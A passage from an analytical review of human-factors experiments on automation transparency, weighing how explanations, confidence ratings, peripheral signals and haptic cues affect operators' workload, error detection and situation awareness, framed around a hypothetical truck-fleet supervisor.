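The experiment isn't strong evidence of a benefit either. The panel gave participants some control over the automation as well as information about it, so the better scores may have come from the control. People can also perform better by working harder. With 24 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in ratings of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller increase in workload.

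The handoff results are easier to accept because the means support the conclusions. When participants decided on the handoffs themselves, they had better comprehension, scored much higher on the radio task, and spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret the shorter looking time as greater trust, but participants may simply have had less need to check what the software had just done.

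### Telling a longer look from an overloaded operator

No single measure can show whether the truck operator's panel overloads her or merely gives her more to look at, but several together could. An experiment would need an eye tracker, the map search as a visual second task, and tones as a second task that leaves her eyes free. She would also rate her workload, and the researchers would report mental demand and effort separately as well as the total. The four likeliest outcomes would look roughly like this:

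| Effect of the panel | Time on the panel | Map search | Response to tones | Rated mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads it in her spare time | Longer | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It takes her eyes but little thought | Longer | Worse | Unchanged | Little change |
| It overloads her | Longer | Worse | Slower | Higher |
| It saves her work | Longer | Same or better | Same or faster | Lower |

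Time on the panel increases in every row, so it can't be used to tell the rows apart. Her effort rating might still rise in the second row, as it did with the heartbeat display.

The comparison display should have the same brightness and size as the panel and show moving symbols that the operator knows she can ignore, rather than being an empty space. Researchers could then compare pupil sizes more fairly and separate the effect of having something else on the screen from the effect of reading and understanding it.

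The researchers could distinguish interest from need by making the map search harder in steps. An operator who reads the panel out of curiosity will probably stop when she gets busy, while one who relies on it will keep looking and do worse at another task. They could identify distrust by asking her how much she trusts each truck and checking whether she turns to its video straight after reading its reason. They would also need to have the trucks make some mistakes, because an operator who has stopped checking the video can still do well on the map, the tones and the questionnaire.

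If the panel overloads her only in the ten seconds after a truck stops unexpectedly, and trucks stop this way six times an hour, she is overloaded for less than 2% of her shift. That would hardly change an hourly average, so the researchers would have to compare her glances, responses and pupil size during those seconds.

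## What supervisors gain when the system is wrong

A supervisor who approves everything is exactly as accurate as the system. She improves on it only when she correctly overrules it. A display that makes her agree more often therefore helps when the system is right and does harm when it is wrong.

Suppose the truck operator receives 100 proposed detours, 90 of them good. Without the panel, she accepts 81 of the good ones and rejects seven of the ten bad ones, so she decides correctly 88 times. With the panel, she accepts 87 good detours but rejects only five bad ones. She now decides correctly 92 times, but sends five trucks the wrong way instead of three. If only 50 of the 100 detours were good and she accepted and rejected at the same rates, the panel would reduce her correct decisions from 80 to about 73.

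Signal detection theory offers a way to tell better judgement from greater willingness to agree. It defines a person's sensitivity as

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a normal curve. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The operator's d′ is 1.81 without the panel and 1.83 with it, so she has become more agreeable and hardly any better at recognising a bad detour.

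A single accuracy figure can hide this change, so it helps to keep four measures apart:

- Correct acceptance is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts. When it is low, she is wasting good advice.
- Correct rejection is the share of wrong recommendations that she turns down. When it is low, the system's errors get past her.
- Detection of failures is whether she notices a mistake when nothing has asked her for a decision.
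- Speed is how long she takes to decide, which matters if something else needs her eyes.

### Advice with its arithmetic on show

Isabella Gegoff and colleagues measured three of these in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their 193 participants, students and local residents, each completed 120 missions of the Australian task in which software recommends one of two unmanned vehicles. The software gave correct advice on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Participants found out after each mission whether the advice had been correct.

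Half the participants had a display showing the software's final scores for each vehicle. The other half had a display that also showed the hazards behind each score and how much each hazard had added or subtracted. The software erred by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. With the fuller display, participants could find such an error by comparing the graph with the map, which might show a hazard missing from the graph.

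| Measure | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejection, with 90% reliable software | 67% | 65% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The fuller display made participants faster, reduced their workload and helped them use good advice. With the simpler display, participants who had the less reliable software used a smaller share of its good advice than those who had the more reliable software, but with the fuller display the two groups used good advice about equally well. The fuller display did not help participants reject bad advice. When the software was 90% reliable, they failed to reject about a third of its wrong recommendations with either display.

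The six-point gain in correct acceptance may also overstate how much more often people accepted good advice. To be counted, a participant had to choose the recommended vehicle and correctly judge whether the software's information was accurate. The software sometimes made an error in its sums but still recommended the better vehicle, so part of the gain may come from people noticing harmless errors, which is a separate benefit.

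The result for wrong advice is less certain than the others because it rests on fewer recommendations. Participants with the more reliable software saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, and their rejection rates varied widely. Judging by the effect sizes in the paper, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about ten percentage points. It could easily have missed a five-point improvement but was very unlikely to have missed a 20-point one. Mercado's experiment included even fewer wrong recommendations, so its evidence on this point is weaker still.

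People with the fuller display rejected 76% of the software's wrong advice when it was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants examined the extra information less closely once they learned the advice was usually good. They did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that participants read the information but failed to understand it. If the truck operator behaves the same way, she will catch a smaller share of her software's errors as it improves.

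### Explaining the rules and displaying confidence

Pharmer and colleagues studied two simpler kinds of transparency in a ship-steering task. Participants had eight seconds to accept or reject advice on which way to turn to avoid another ship. They had first learned two navigation rules, one of which was to pass behind the other ship, usually by turning right.

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students received 32 recommendations to turn, four of them wrong. The software took the navigation rules into account, which it had not done in an earlier experiment, and the researchers told participants so in advance. Participants followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier experiment. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%.

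This looks like a gain on both sides, with nothing added to the screen. However, the software and the instructions changed together, and the comparison spans separate experiments with few wrong recommendations. Even after the improvement, participants followed wrong advice (68%) almost as often as right advice (72%), so they were still poor at telling the two apart.

In the second experiment, 56 students did a similar task in which eight of the 32 recommended turns were wrong. Half of the students also saw the software's confidence rating for each recommendation. Students who saw the ratings followed 76% of the correct recommendations, and the others followed 75%. For the wrong recommendations, the figures were 61% and 51%. Students with ratings therefore followed bad advice more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

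The confidence ratings may have failed to help partly because they understated how much the software's reliability varied. On the hardest turns, the software reported 65–69% confidence but was right only 58% of the time. On the easiest, it reported 75–80% and was always right. A participant who saw "67%" on one turn and "77%" on another had little reason to treat the two turns differently, although the software was far more reliable on the second. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports a similar failure in a task other than the ship task.

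Pharmer and colleagues report that, in their second experiment, participants who rejected wrong advice passed an average of about 21 pixels from the other ship, while those who followed it passed at a safer average distance of about 57. One would expect the opposite. The labels may be reversed, or the software's combined score for safety, efficiency and rules may have counted some safe turns as wrong. Until this is clear, the experiment is better evidence of whether people follow wrong advice than of whether following it is dangerous.

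These two experiments provide little information about speed or workload, because participants had the same fixed time to respond and the questionnaire covered trust and reliability instead of effort. Trust was a poor predictor of behaviour. In the first experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Another experiment shows that an explanation can raise trust without improving judgement. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used an aid that was right 87% of the time, and some also received an explanation. The explanation raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. But when the aid was wrong, participants followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation had no effect on this.

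### Guiding a convoy with and without reasons

The best evidence that people can catch more of a system's errors when it gives a reason comes from the convoy simulation with the RoboLeader software. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments, each with 60 participants. Over three missions of about half an hour each, every participant received 18 suggestions to change the convoy's route, six of them wrong. They also watched camera feeds for threats and read messages from a commander.

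One group of 20 received only the suggestion. A second also received the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third received the reason and the number of hours since the bomb was reported. All three groups could have worked out the right answer without RoboLeader, because the map showed possible dangers and the commander reported by message whether they were real or had cleared.

The map marked dangers only on the current route in the first experiment, but on the alternative route as well in the second. RoboLeader's reasons became longer to match, listing each danger and whether it had high, medium or low weight in the decision. The table gives the averages for each group. The d′ values are rough because they come from these averages rather than from each person's answers.

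| Measure | Exp. 1: no reason | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason and age | Exp. 2: no reason | Exp. 2: reason | Exp. 2: reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Decision time (s) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
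| Threats detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Average fixation (ms) | 265 | 289 | 266 | 279 | 264 | 272 |

In the first experiment, people given a reason accepted fewer than a fifth of the wrong suggestions, compared with more than half among people not given one. Those given a reason rejected hardly any more of the right suggestions, so they were better at telling right from wrong ones. They also took no longer to decide and detected just as many threats, with fewer false alarms.

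A likely explanation is that the reason gave participants something specific to check. If RoboLeader's reason was to avoid a bomb, they could look for a message from the commander saying that the bomb was gone. A confidence rating of 67% gives a person nothing to check. This would not explain why Gegoff's fuller display did not increase correct rejection, since it gave people plenty to check. But even her simpler display showed how the software had scored the vehicles, so she compared a detailed explanation with a shorter one, while Wright and colleagues compared a reason with none.

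Adding the report's age undid much of the improvement. People who received it accepted 2.65 wrong suggestions on average, which is not reliably better than having no reason. They almost certainly had time to read the age, since it was a single number. They knew what it meant, but nobody had told them how to use it, and a bomb reported four hours ago might or might not still be there. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes the result better evidence against unclear details than against detailed displays in general. Bhaskara concluded that too much information can make performance worse, but she cites only two studies by Wright and colleagues for the decline, so her review adds little independent support.

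In the second experiment, reasons had no reliable benefit at either level of detail. Participants without reasons already accepted only one wrong suggestion in six, which left less room for improvement. With the fuller map, these participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those without reasons in the first experiment (1.00 compared with 3.25), but they also rejected more of the 12 right ones (3.75 compared with 0.85). Their d′ was about the same, and they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. They seem to have been more sceptical of RoboLeader without being much better at judging it, although the comparison is less secure because the two experiments used different people.

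In the second experiment, people who received the most detailed messages also detected the fewest threats, about seven fewer than people who received only the reason. That would be a serious drawback, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .052) and was one of many the researchers tested.

Neither experiment suggests that reasons increased workload. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ reliably between groups, and in the second experiment they averaged 67 without a reason, 63 with one, and 61 when the reason's age was also shown. Pupils were also widest in the group without reasons. Fixations were longest with the reason alone in the first experiment but shortest with it in the second, and neither difference was reliable. (The printed table for the second experiment appears to have swapped the labels for the number and length of fixations.) The eye-tracking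 measurements are averages over whole missions, so they do not show how long people spent looking at RoboLeader's messages.

In the first experiment, the group given the reason alone caught the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability. A manufacturer that chose a display by asking users which they preferred could therefore choose one with which they miss more errors.

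### Errors caught against events missed

Suppose the truck operator's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Without an explanation, she rejects 60% of the wrong ones, or 30. With an explanation, she rejects 80%, or 40, so she catches ten more errors.

Reading the explanation takes her two seconds each time, or 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) in total. Suppose also that a flood warning appears on another screen for a few seconds every five minutes on average, so that between six and seven appear during those 33 minutes. If reading reduces her chance of noticing a warning from 90% to 75%, she misses about one more warning, which is worth accepting to catch ten errors.

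Now suppose the software improves and makes only five wrong recommendations in 1,000. The same increase in her rejection rate now catches one more error, but she still reads 1,000 explanations and misses one more warning. If a missed warning does as much harm as a wrong recommendation, the explanations no longer reduce the total harm.

The break-even point does not depend on the number of recommendations. If a share p of them are wrong, the explanation raises the rejection rate by g and takes t seconds to read, other events occur every T seconds, and reading lowers their detection by m, the two sides are level when

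p = (t × m) / (T × g) = (2 × 0.15) / (300 × 0.20) = 0.005

With these figures, the explanation prevents more harm than it causes if more than 0.5% of recommendations are wrong. If missing a warning does ten times as much harm as accepting a wrong recommendation, the threshold rises to 5%, and the explanation prevents only as much harm as it causes, even for the software that makes 50 errors.

The calculation leaves out the 950 recommendations that are right. If the explanation makes the operator more suspicious and she rejects one more in every hundred of them, she loses nine or ten good recommendations, about as many as the extra errors she catches. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each mistake. Rejecting a good detour may delay a truck by ten minutes, while accepting a bad one may put it under water. Judging a display mainly by how it performs when the system is wrong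 makes the most sense when accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

The experiments provide evidence for some of the quantities in the calculation and none for others:

| Quantity | In the example | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 5%, then 0.5% | At most 10% or 35% (Gegoff and colleagues); 12.5% and 25% of turns (Pharmer and colleagues); 33% (Wright and colleagues) |
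| Change in rejection of wrong advice | +20 points | −2 points with 90% reliable software (Gegoff); −9 with confidence ratings (Pharmer); +35 and +2 with reasons (Wright) |
| Extra time per decision | 2 s | −4.5 s for correct decisions (Gegoff); −0.1 s and +1.7 s with reasons (Wright) |
| Events missed while reading | 15 points fewer detected | Not measured |
| Harm from each kind of error | Equal | Not measured |

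The assumed gain of 20 points is within the range of the results, but a gain that large appeared only in the first RoboLeader experiment, where one suggestion in three was wrong and participants therefore had good reason to check. Gegoff's results suggest that people reject a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. If the gain shrank to ten points for software with five errors in 1,000 recommendations, the explanation would help the operator catch only about one more error in every 2,000 recommendations, and the operator would miss two more warnings over the same 2,000. An experiment like Gegoff's could not test such reliable software, because 120 missions would contain less than one wrong recommendation on average.

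The assumed two seconds may be too pessimistic, since Gegoff's participants decided faster with the fuller display. Saving 4.5 seconds on each of 1,000 decisions would give the operator about 75 minutes to watch for other things, which could make the display worth having even if she caught no more errors. Participants may have saved some of this time by skipping checks, but rejection rates hardly changed, so those checks probably weren't catching many errors.

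The biggest gap is in what people miss while they read. Participants in the vehicle and ship tasks had nothing else to watch for. RoboLeader's users did, but the simulation paused from when they acknowledged a suggestion until they accepted or rejected it, so they could spend 12 seconds on a decision without missing a threat. Their threat detection therefore cannot show how much the truck operator would miss while reading, because her trucks would keep moving and the flood warnings would keep appearing.

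All these experiments also gave people a recommendation to judge, so none tested whether an explanation helps someone detect a failure unprompted, as participants had to in the study of near-perfect automation. If a truck drives towards a flooded road, a panel that displays "road dry" could help the operator if she happens to compare it with the video, but it could also reassure her that she doesn't need to look.

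## Whether the information can be taken in without another panel to read

The truck operator may miss a flood warning because she has to look away from it to read an explanation. The problem may be the separate panel rather than the explanation. The manufacturer could instead put the reason on the video she already watches, signal a change with a light at the edge of her vision, use a spoken message, or make her seat vibrate. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the effect of transparency on workload may depend on display design as well as on the amount of information. They advise designers to consider building the information into existing displays.

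### Putting the reason on the video

Reading the panel took 1.5 seconds in every ten, or 0.15 of the operator's looking time. Suppose the manufacturer replaces it with a short caption on each video feed. If the caption adds c seconds to each look, and she looks at each of the four feeds every eight seconds, it takes up

4c/8 = c/2

of her looking time. The caption takes less time than the panel if c is below 0.3 seconds, which is about one fixation. An arrow showing where the truck will turn next might fit within that limit. A sentence would not, if she had to read it at every look.

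However, she only has to read a caption when it changes, and she will probably notice the change because she is already looking at the feed. If each truck's reason changes every two minutes and takes 1.5 seconds to read, the four captions take 4 × 1.5/120 = 0.05 of her time, a third of what the panel took. She also saves the time it takes to turn to another screen and back.

Placing the information on the video might also help her catch mistakes that she would have no reason to check for when reading the panel, such as a tarpaulin classified as a person. If the software draws a box labeled "person" around the tarpaulin, she can see the label and the tarpaulin together. Similarly, the word "dry" would be easier to doubt over brown water than on a panel. But labels can cover what she needs to see, and four feeds full of arrows and boxes may be harder to watch than plain video.

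### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Experiments by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson give this idea some support. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, they report three studies of licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant.

In the first two, the automation consisted of many separate devices that worked on particular parts of the plant. For example, a controller regulates a temperature or pressure, an interlock blocks actions that would be dangerous at that moment, and an automatic program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order. The transparent versions showed this activity next to the components on the operators' normal displays and added spoken and visual reports of it.

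In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran the plant by carrying out operating procedures. Two extra displays showed which part of a sequence the agent was executing, its past and current activities, its upcoming actions and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its instrument readings.

The table compares each transparent version with its less transparent equivalent, as van de Merwe and colleagues report the results.

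| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Devices acting on particular components | One agent running the plant |
| Main place for the added information | Beside the components, with spoken reports | Two separate displays |
| Workload | Lower perceived task complexity | No difference |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
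| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |

Operators in the third experiment also verified system information less when they had the extra displays. This may be because the displays let them follow the agent without looking at the plant. Without the displays, operators would have had to study the plant's readings to follow the agent, so they would already have been looking in the right place when a reading went wrong.

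The experiments don't prove that information helps when it is beside the components and does harm when it is on a separate screen, because the automation changed along with the displays. An operator can check a valve controller against one or two readings, whereas an agent that starts up a plant may do dozens of things whose purpose becomes clear only later. The first two experiments also included some dedicated displays for controllers and programs, so not all the information was on displays the operators already used. Skraaning and Jamieson draw a conclusion about the type of automation, warning designers not to assume that the benefits of transparency extend to agents.

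But the change in automation can't explain the whole result. In the third experiment, the agent did the same job with and without the extra displays, and operators still detected fewer deviations when they had the displays. It's uncertain whether they would have detected more if the same information had appeared beside the components. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of operators the same agent and the same information, and change only where the information appeared.

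*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 study that appears to be this third experiment. The agent took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did some basic monitoring for deviations, while the operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, so some of them may have been learning to use the displays when they should have been watching the plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which makes the effect of any one change harder to isolate.

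The researchers had expected operators to lose track of the plant once the agent took over. They searched the performance data for signs of this and found 17 probable cases, but concluded, after experts had examined them, that the expected decline was absent. The operators who missed deviations had therefore probably not lost track of the plant altogether.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) cite the 2009 experiment in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* as a demonstration that showing operators how automation works can overload them and distract them from their core tasks. The unchanged workload ratings don't support the claim about overload. Distraction fits the missed deviations better, but the displays may also have reassured operators into checking less. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations, because a distracted operator would look at the new displays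 instead of the plant's readings, while a reassured one might look at neither.

### Showing the supervisor nothing

A designer can also spare people from having to look at the automation by not displaying it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skids without alerting the driver. They see little technical reason to display its workings, since the driver has no part in what it does.

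Their opposite example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. They assumed the software would never need a pilot's help, and left it out of the flight crew manual. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and both aircraft crashed after the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

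Boeing considered a light to warn of a failure in this software, but later merged it with the warning for a related system. Pilots need almost no time to look at a light, so the fear of overloading them is a poor argument against one. But the light would not have explained why the nose was dropping, which the pilots also needed to know.

### A car that warned its driver by sight, sound and touch

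Multiple resource theory suggests using another sense when the eyes are busy. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested an interface that used three senses at once. Their 40 participants, aged 39 to 65, drove a simulated car that kept its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The automation could not handle sharp bends, erased road markings, dense fog, or a much slower vehicle ahead, so participants had to take over in those situations.

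One group had a basic instrument cluster that displayed which functions were on. For the other group, the researchers added several signals:

- A cloud on the instrument cluster grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached a limit. The researchers placed it where drivers could notice it at the edge of their vision.
- A pop-up message gave the cause and the action to take, with an icon and a few words, such as an instruction to slow to 85 km/h for a sharp bend.
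- Two falling notes told the driver to take over the steering, and three told her to take over the speed as well.
- The steering wheel stiffened while the automation was steering and jerked three times when it stopped.

Participants attended three sessions a week apart. In the first and last, they drove for 30 minutes through 20 events, four of which caused the automation to suspend some or all of its control.

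The group with the added signals rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2 for the other group. Both groups found the drive easier by the last session, but the gap did not narrow significantly. Both ratings are low, and Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that a little more work may help drivers who would otherwise have too little to do. The same increase would be less welcome for a supervisor who is already busy.

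The added signals also drew participants' eyes to the instrument cluster. Before the automation failed on roads with erased markings, participants with these signals spent 13% of their looking time on the cluster, compared with 5% in the other group. They also looked at it more before sharp bends, but the paper's figures conflict, with 10% and 2% in the text and 42–50% and 8–9% in a table. The groups did not differ significantly in traffic jams or fog.

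In return, participants learned more about some of the automation's limits. They scored 6.2 out of 10 for knowing that it could not handle every bend, against 4.3 in the other group, and 3.8 against 2.0 for knowing its limits in traffic. They did not know more about fog or erased markings, possibly because they didn't have time to read those warnings, which lasted only three seconds, against 20 for bends and eight for traffic.

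The drivers who received the messages knew more, but this did not make them drive better in bends or traffic. Their trust in the automation rose more than the other group's, which suggests that getting the messages reassured them whether or not it helped them take over.

### Noticing a signal without looking at it

In fog, by contrast, participants with the added signals stayed closer to the centre of the lane after the automation suspended itself, deviating by about 0.30 metres on average compared with 0.43 for the other group. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its table and conclusion agree with the order given here.) The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the four situations tested (p = .007). Yet these participants had not looked at the instrument cluster any more than the other group had.

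Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the growing cloud at the edge of their vision and got ready to take over without reading the message. They distinguish signs, such as the cloud's size and colour, from symbols, such as icons and text. People can respond to a sign quickly and with little thought, but have to interpret a symbol. On this account, participants read the messages before bends and learned about the automation, whereas in fog they responded to the cloud and drove better.

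This result is promising for peripheral displays, but it is a weak test of them because the same participants also heard the notes and felt the steering wheel jerk. Either signal could have improved their steering without a glance at the cluster. A group with only the cloud would have shown whether the cloud was responsible. The explanation also doesn't account for why participants drove no better in the other situations, where they had the same kinds of signal.

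Monsaingeon and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which gradual displays, pulsing lights or changing colours helped drivers anticipate failures and take over faster. An experiment on people reading in a fully automated car is closer to the truck operator's situation, because reading is a competing visual task. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* that peripheral information improved the readers' situation awareness but did not reduce their workload. For an operator trying to finish a map search, better awareness with no added workload would be a good result.

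### Feeling where the hazards are

In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether touch could replace looking entirely. Eighteen students and research staff monitored an automated car or drone through four camera feeds on large screens. After about ten seconds, a sound warned them of a hazard, and up to three other vehicles converged on theirs from about 50 metres away. The participants then reported, with no time limit, how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

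They did this with the screens alone, with the screens off and a vibrating vest on, and with both. The vest had 40 small motors. For the car, a one-second vibration on the back showed which of eight surrounding vehicles was approaching. For the drone, the hazard could be in any of 14 positions at three heights, so additional vibrations on the chest or abdomen showed whether it was in the upper or lower layer.

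Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and their situation awareness with SART. SART adds up ratings of how well a person understands the situation and how much attention she can supply, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation is.

| Measure | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
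| Understanding, car | 4.99 | 5.27 | 5.88 |
| Understanding, drone | 4.30 | 4.95 | 5.09 |
| Workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 instead of 25.5 for awareness of the car with both, but the separate ratings add up to the higher figure.)

Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest than with the screens alone, whether or not they could also see the screens. Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough to keep a supervisor aware of hazards.

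The separate ratings suggest that this conclusion is too strong. With the vest alone, more than half of the improvement in the awareness score came from participants rating the situation as less demanding. For the drone, the score rose by 5.5 points, with 3.3 from lower demand and about 2.0 from better understanding. The demand questions ask how complex, variable and unstable the situation is, and a situation with many drones may well seem simpler to someone who can't see them. Understanding did not differ significantly between the vest alone and the screens alone.

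The evidence is better for combining the vest with the screens, which significantly improved understanding compared with either alone. For the car, understanding accounted for nearly two thirds of the rise in the awareness score. Participants could feel where a vehicle was coming from and then look in that direction to confirm what they had felt.

All these scores are participants' own opinions. Wang and colleagues asked them to report the hazards aloud but give no figures for how accurate the reports were. They also cite a comparison in which SART was more closely associated with people's confidence than with what they knew. A person who feels three clear taps on her back may be confident about three hazards whether or not she has located them correctly.

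The workload result is uncertain too. With 18 participants, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. For both the car and the drone, the average workload rating was slightly higher with the vest and screens together than with screens alone, so the vest may have added a little work, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

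### Why the car's signals raised workload and the vest did not

The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why their results on whether using several senses adds work seem to conflict. In the car, sound and touch were added along with a new visual display, and participants looked at it, at least before bends and erased markings. The vest added nothing to the screens, and in one condition it replaced them. The extra workload in the car may have come from the cloud and the pop-up messages rather than from the notes and the steering wheel. This is a guess, because Monsaingeon and colleagues did not test the signals separately.

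The tasks also differed. The drivers had to read a message, decide what to do and sometimes take control of a moving car, while Wang's participants only had to report what they had noticed, and the vest's signals contained much of the answer. Supervisors will probably find it more demanding to act on a signal than to repeat it.

Neither experiment tested supervisors who had a separate visual task, the case where touch should help most. The drivers had only the road and their instruments to watch, and Wang's participants had only the hazards. Wang and colleagues cite two relevant meta-analyses. In one, adding touch to a visual display improved performance most when workload was high. In the other, touch worked better than a visual signal for asking drivers to take over while they were doing something visually demanding. These results favour a vibration for the truck operator during her map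 search, at least as a way to get her attention.

Vibrations could take up much less of her looking time than the panel. Suppose the trucks send her 30 vibrations an hour and each one leads her to look at a feed for six seconds. That takes 180 seconds an hour, or 5% of her looking time, compared with 15% for the panel. She would also be watching video of a truck that might need her help, instead of reading a list of reasons for four trucks that are mostly driving normally.

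### How much a tone or a vibration can convey

An operator can learn from a vibration which truck to look at, but she would struggle to learn why it stopped. With four trucks and five possible reasons for stopping, she would need to know 20 patterns, more than the 14 positions in the drone task. Those positions were already hard to convey by touch. Participants had to translate places on their bodies into directions in space, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people are less accurate at recognising torso vibrations that combine direction with height.

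Timing also limits these signals. In pilot tests for the vest, sweeping vibrations worked well for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers used simple taps. If two trucks stop within a second of each other, the operator may not be able to tell the signals apart when she most needs to. She also can't go back to a vibration or tone after it ends, as she can to a line of text.

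Speech can convey reasons. In the second of the nuclear experiments, operators rated their situation awareness higher when the spoken reports explained why equipment had failed. In the first, where the system reported only which equipment had failed, there was no such improvement. But a spoken sentence takes several seconds, reports from two trucks can't usefully play at once, and a radio call may drown out a report. A light at the edge of vision doesn't interfere with anything, but the operator may not notice it while she is concentrating on the map.

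Repeated signals can also become annoying. An operator who feels 30 vibrations an hour, most of them for trucks that turn out to be fine, may start to ignore them or take the vest off. Wang's participants wore the vest for part of a session that lasted at most two hours, with a hazard in every trial. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit might not carry over to longer sessions or less eventful monitoring.

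Like any other prompt, these signals come only when the software detects a problem, and the vest experiment included no trials in which the software missed a hazard. An operator who has learned to wait for a vibration may be looking at the map when a truck drives into water that its software has classified as dry road. She could still catch that mistake from a label on the video if she looks at the feed.

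## Whether the information should be on show all the time

The truck operator doesn't need the trucks' reasons for most of her shift, wherever the manufacturer puts them. It therefore also has to decide when they should appear. There are three main policies:

- Always shown. The panel stays on, so the operator never has to decide whether to open it, and she can learn where each item is. The usual failure is clutter. When one truck does something odd, its reason is one line among many that don't matter.
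- Shown on request. The panel stays closed until she asks about a truck. She may read a reason more carefully if she has chosen to read it, and she can leave the panel closed while she searches the map. The policy fails when she doesn't know there is anything to ask about.
- Shown when software estimates that she needs it. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues for this kind of timing because people's sense of control changes with fatigue and the demands of the task, so the same explanation can help at one moment and overwhelm at another. The policy fails when the estimate is wrong.

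The first policy has the most evidence behind it, because most experiments on transparency used displays that stayed the same throughout a task. In the combined Australian experiments, people decided faster and reported less work when the display always showed more information. *Transparent Automated Advice* suggests that this kind of display reduced workload because it used icons and graphs, while other researchers had mostly used text. A permanent panel of symbols might therefore burden the truck operator less than one of sentences. But the Australian participants made one decision at a time, so we can learn little from these results about the clutter from three trucks that are driving normally.

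### Asking for the reasons

Reading the permanent panel took 15% of the operator's looking time, or 540 seconds an hour. If opening the panel on request and reading one truck's reason takes four seconds, she would have to do it 135 times an hour to spend as much time. At 20 requests an hour, she would spend 80 seconds.

Early evidence for showing information only on request was encouraging. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared people who could request information about an agent's advice with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, those who could request information asked for more on 68% of trials, decided faster and trusted the system more, with similar accuracy. However, stepping through every screen is slow, so the comparison doesn't show that asking is better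 than having everything in view.

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The students chose between unmanned vehicles using advice that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the simpler display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 with a choice between them. Opening the fuller display took one click and caused no delay.

Even so, students asked for more information on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About a sixth of them never asked for it in the first experiment, and nearly a quarter never did in the second. In the first experiment, students tended to ask on missions they had already rated as harder. Those missions averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they asked hardly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of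 missions compared with 37%). If the truck operator behaves the same way, she will ask about a truck when the situation looks complicated, but not necessarily when an error would be dangerous.

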